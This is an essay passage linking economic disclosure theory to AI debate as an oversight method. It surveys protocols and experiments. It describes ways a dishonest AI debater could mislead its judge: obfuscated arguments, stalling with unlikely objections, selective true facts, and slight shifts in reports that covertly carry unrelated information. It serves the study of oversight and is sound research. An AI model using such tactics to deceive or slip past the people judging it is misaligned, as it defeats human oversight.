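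Collusion doesn't always reduce what the decision maker learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider a joint venture that would let two drug companies coordinate their clinical trials. The venture might leave patients better informed if each company can test only its own drug, but not if each could already test both drugs as thoroughly as the two could together.

Parties can also keep each other quiet without any agreement. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties speak in turn, one may withhold information it would like known, because revealing it would prompt the others to reveal more and leave that party worse off. For example, two companies in a lawsuit might each have proof of the other's safety violations, and the court might not hear about either set of violations.

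## How far AI debate fits the model

AI debate leaves the two sides no reason to protect each other by staying silent, because whatever one debater gains the other loses. *AI safety via debate* proposes the following game:

1. Two AIs see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
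5. The winner gets a reward, and the loser gets an equal penalty.

The debate game trains the AIs. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that an AI will learn to answer honestly if an opponent would expose its mistakes. Their hope depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say researchers have to test in each setting.

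Suppose a judge can only check whether a single number is prime, and she wants to know how many primes there are below 100. The answer is 25, but one debater says 26. It then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong one, and the first debater has to do the same for that half. After about seven splits they disagree about one number, which the judge checks.

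The 2018 paper describes the advantage of a second debater in terms of computational complexity. With one AI, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

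### How the parts correspond

The judge corresponds to the decision maker, and the zero-sum reward gives the debaters opposed interests. But debaters are rewarded for winning, while the parties in the 1986 model care about the decision itself. If both debaters give the same wrong answer, neither is then rewarded for revealing the truth. An argument like Milgrom and Roberts's still applies earlier, when the debaters choose their answers. A debater that could prove the right answer would do better to give that answer, because it would then be certain to win.

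The theorem also requires that the party with a motive to correct a mistake know the facts. The 2018 paper has an AI debate a copy of itself so that neither side is much stronger, which only partly meets this requirement.

AI debate fits the model's assumption of verifiable disclosure less well, because debaters can make false arguments. The paper requires only that the material they reveal from a source "cannot be a lie". If nobody can show the judge a coin, for example, no debate can settle whether it landed heads. A little hard evidence may be enough, though. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't, and each may show her one pixel. If one debater lies about a pixel's color, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A debater who doesn't reveal it in effect concedes the point.

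Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested a simpler version with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One program argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify, to a neural network that acted as judge. The researchers had trained this judge on randomly chosen pixels. It identified the correct digit this often:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, ten possible digits | Debate, ten possible digits | Debate, two named digits |
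|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's main result compares a judge shown random pixels with a judge shown a debate over two named digits, so part of the gain comes from making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the judge had to choose among all ten digits in both cases, debate still helped, but by less.

This judge was naive, since it treated the pixels as a random sample even though the debaters had selected them. The liar often passed off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suggest this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater had a motive to correct the mistake but could not show the best proof, such as a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

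### Whether debate drew on the 1986 paper

There is no evidence that Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 paper influenced AI debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, a method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI. They cite nothing by Milgrom or Roberts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) and *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) analyze debates with verifiable evidence, but neither cites the 1986 paper.

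*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closer. It cites Milgrom's 1981 paper on verifiable disclosure and lists as an open problem how an AI's choice of what to reveal affects debate. The link between debate and the 1986 theorem is therefore an analogy.

### A judge who can't take in the whole proof

The analogy is weakest where the theorem assumes that the decision maker can follow any proof, however long. A debate judge may run out of time or fail to understand the proof.

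Kovařík and Carey study the time limit in a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters give their answers and then take turns revealing features, *N* each. The judge can check any feature, so the debaters don't lie about them. She updates her beliefs correctly on the features she sees but ignores that the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins.

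If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them on its own. This is essentially Milgrom and Roberts's argument. But with *N* + 1 relevant features, the judge can be completely wrong.

Suppose a machine is safe only if all four of its parts are sound, which they are, and each debater can show the judge three facts. One debater argues that the machine is safe and shows that three parts are sound. The other shows three irrelevant facts. The judge has to guess about the fourth part, so she puts the probability that the machine is safe at 50% if half of all such parts are sound, and at 1% if only one in a hundred is. In the extreme, which is Kovařík and Carey's worst case, she gives the last part no chance of being sound, so both debaters do best to say that the machine is unsafe.

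Kovařík and Carey don't consider a skeptical judge, but their example implies that she would reach the right answer if one debater argued each side. If any part had been faulty, the debater arguing that the machine was unsafe could have proved its case by showing her that part. It showed her the paint instead, so she can conclude that all four parts are sound. This reasoning works for any number of parts, provided she knows that this debater would have found a fault if there were one.

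A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where the dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The honest debater then has to use a statement to point out the fix, and may run out of statements before making its own case.

Limited time is also a problem when each fact is only weak evidence. Suppose ten equally strong, independent facts support one answer and three support the other, and each debater has time to show only three. The facts shown cancel out, so the judge's belief doesn't change.

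### Rules that reward having more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer show that a judge in this position can do better if she announces in advance how she will pick the winner. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have coincided more often with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 coincided with one and 8 with the other, but she doesn't know which is which. Two economists who want opposite answers know all the cases, and she has time to check four from each.

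Both economists can supply four cases, so she learns nothing from the cases alone. But she could announce that she prefers cases from countries with seven-letter names. Although the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, the economist with 32 cases to choose from is more likely to have some that qualify.

A more general version of this rule ranks all possible submissions at random beforehand, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked one wins. If each submits a single case, the economist with 32 cases has a 32/40, or 80%, chance of winning. If each submits a set of four, that economist has 35,960 possible sets and the other has 70, so the chance rises to 99.8%. Heckett and Conitzer also give a rule that is right at least 99.99% of the time if the economists know each other's cases.

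The politician must know that the evidence is this lopsided, and she must stick to her rule, whereas the decision maker in a persuasion game does whatever seems best once she has heard the reports. In general, even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, its opponent might split an easy question into a thousand difficult subclaims, one of which is false, when neither AI can tell which. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments where people debated physics questions. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists solving this problem as one of the requirements for debate to work.

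The problem undermines both competition and skepticism. The debater with a motive to correct the mistake can't prove where it is, and a skeptical judge would wrongly treat that failure as a concession. Using two copies of the same AI may not help, because both are likely to miss the same flaw.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues respond by changing what each debater has to do. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither AI can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

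The estimator can therefore put a somewhat low probability on each of the thousand subclaims instead of finding the false one. A prover that doesn't know which subclaim is false can't reliably show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. As in Shin's model of a court, the side that should be able to produce proof loses if it doesn't.

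But an honest prover can also lose, because it is guaranteed a winning strategy only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not overturn the conclusion. An argument with a thousand steps that must all hold is not stable, because even with 99.9% confidence in each step, one mistake is expected on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

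*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose an AI claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 support it, so the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that doesn't know which claims are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have a chance of at least about 26% of hitting a false one.

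If the AI says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one error would overturn its conclusion, and checking one paper at random might find that error only 2% of the time. The protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the AI then loses even if it was telling the truth.

If checking a paper is too hard for the judge, the debaters repeat the procedure on claims about that paper. With three levels and at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a lie. An honest AI with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can run the debate repeatedly. About 300 runs would expose a lie 99% of the time, whereas three levels of 99 claims contain nearly a million claims at the bottom.

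Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. In their protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it only asks for human judgments, without using any information about how people reach them.

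The machine that is safe only if every part is sound is a difficult case for this protocol. If one of four parts is faulty, checking a part at random finds the fault a quarter of the time. With a thousand parts, it finds the fault one time in a thousand, so a judge who can check only a few parts would have to reject the claim that the machine is safe, even if it were true. A skeptical judge could accept the claim, but only if she knew that the opponent could find a fault if there was one.

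### What else the judge learns

Debaters still have some freedom even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue examined a debate in which one AI reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report it considers inaccurate. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the first AI can shift its reports slightly to convey information about something unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the AI's chance of winning. Holland and colleagues limit this by also checking for errors that persist across rounds.

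Debaters could do something similar with ordinary arguments. For example, an AI that can easily prove a bridge unsafe might choose the true facts that most damage a particular contractor's reputation. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the decision maker makes the right decision.

### One AI or two

Experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an assigned answer and responds to the judge's questions. This resembles Milgrom and Roberts's comparison between one interested party and two, except that the experimenters typically assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

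In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline and used people as debaters. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about long texts and could quote passages as evidence, which is a form of verifiable disclosure. The judges asked questions and gave a probability for each answer. In earlier experiments on the same set of questions, debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

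Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) compared debate with consultancy using AI debaters. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that judges in all three studies were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. When the consultants were people, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, as economic theory would predict.

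The size of the advantage probably depends on how often the consultant has to defend a wrong answer. The 2018 proposal lets both AIs choose their answers, and a consultant with the same freedom might mislead the judge less often. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that an AI that sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it better than an AI that an experimenter has told to defend it. A judge might then find the mistake harder to spot.

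Most people who ask an AI for advice are in the position of a consultancy judge, because they use only one model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc show that such users can protect themselves without a second AI if they choose their own checks. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule satisfies all *J* of the organizer's requirements. If the claim is false, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing it, however the AI responds. The organizer needs a complete list of the requirements, but she doesn't have to know the AI's objective or what it might be hiding.
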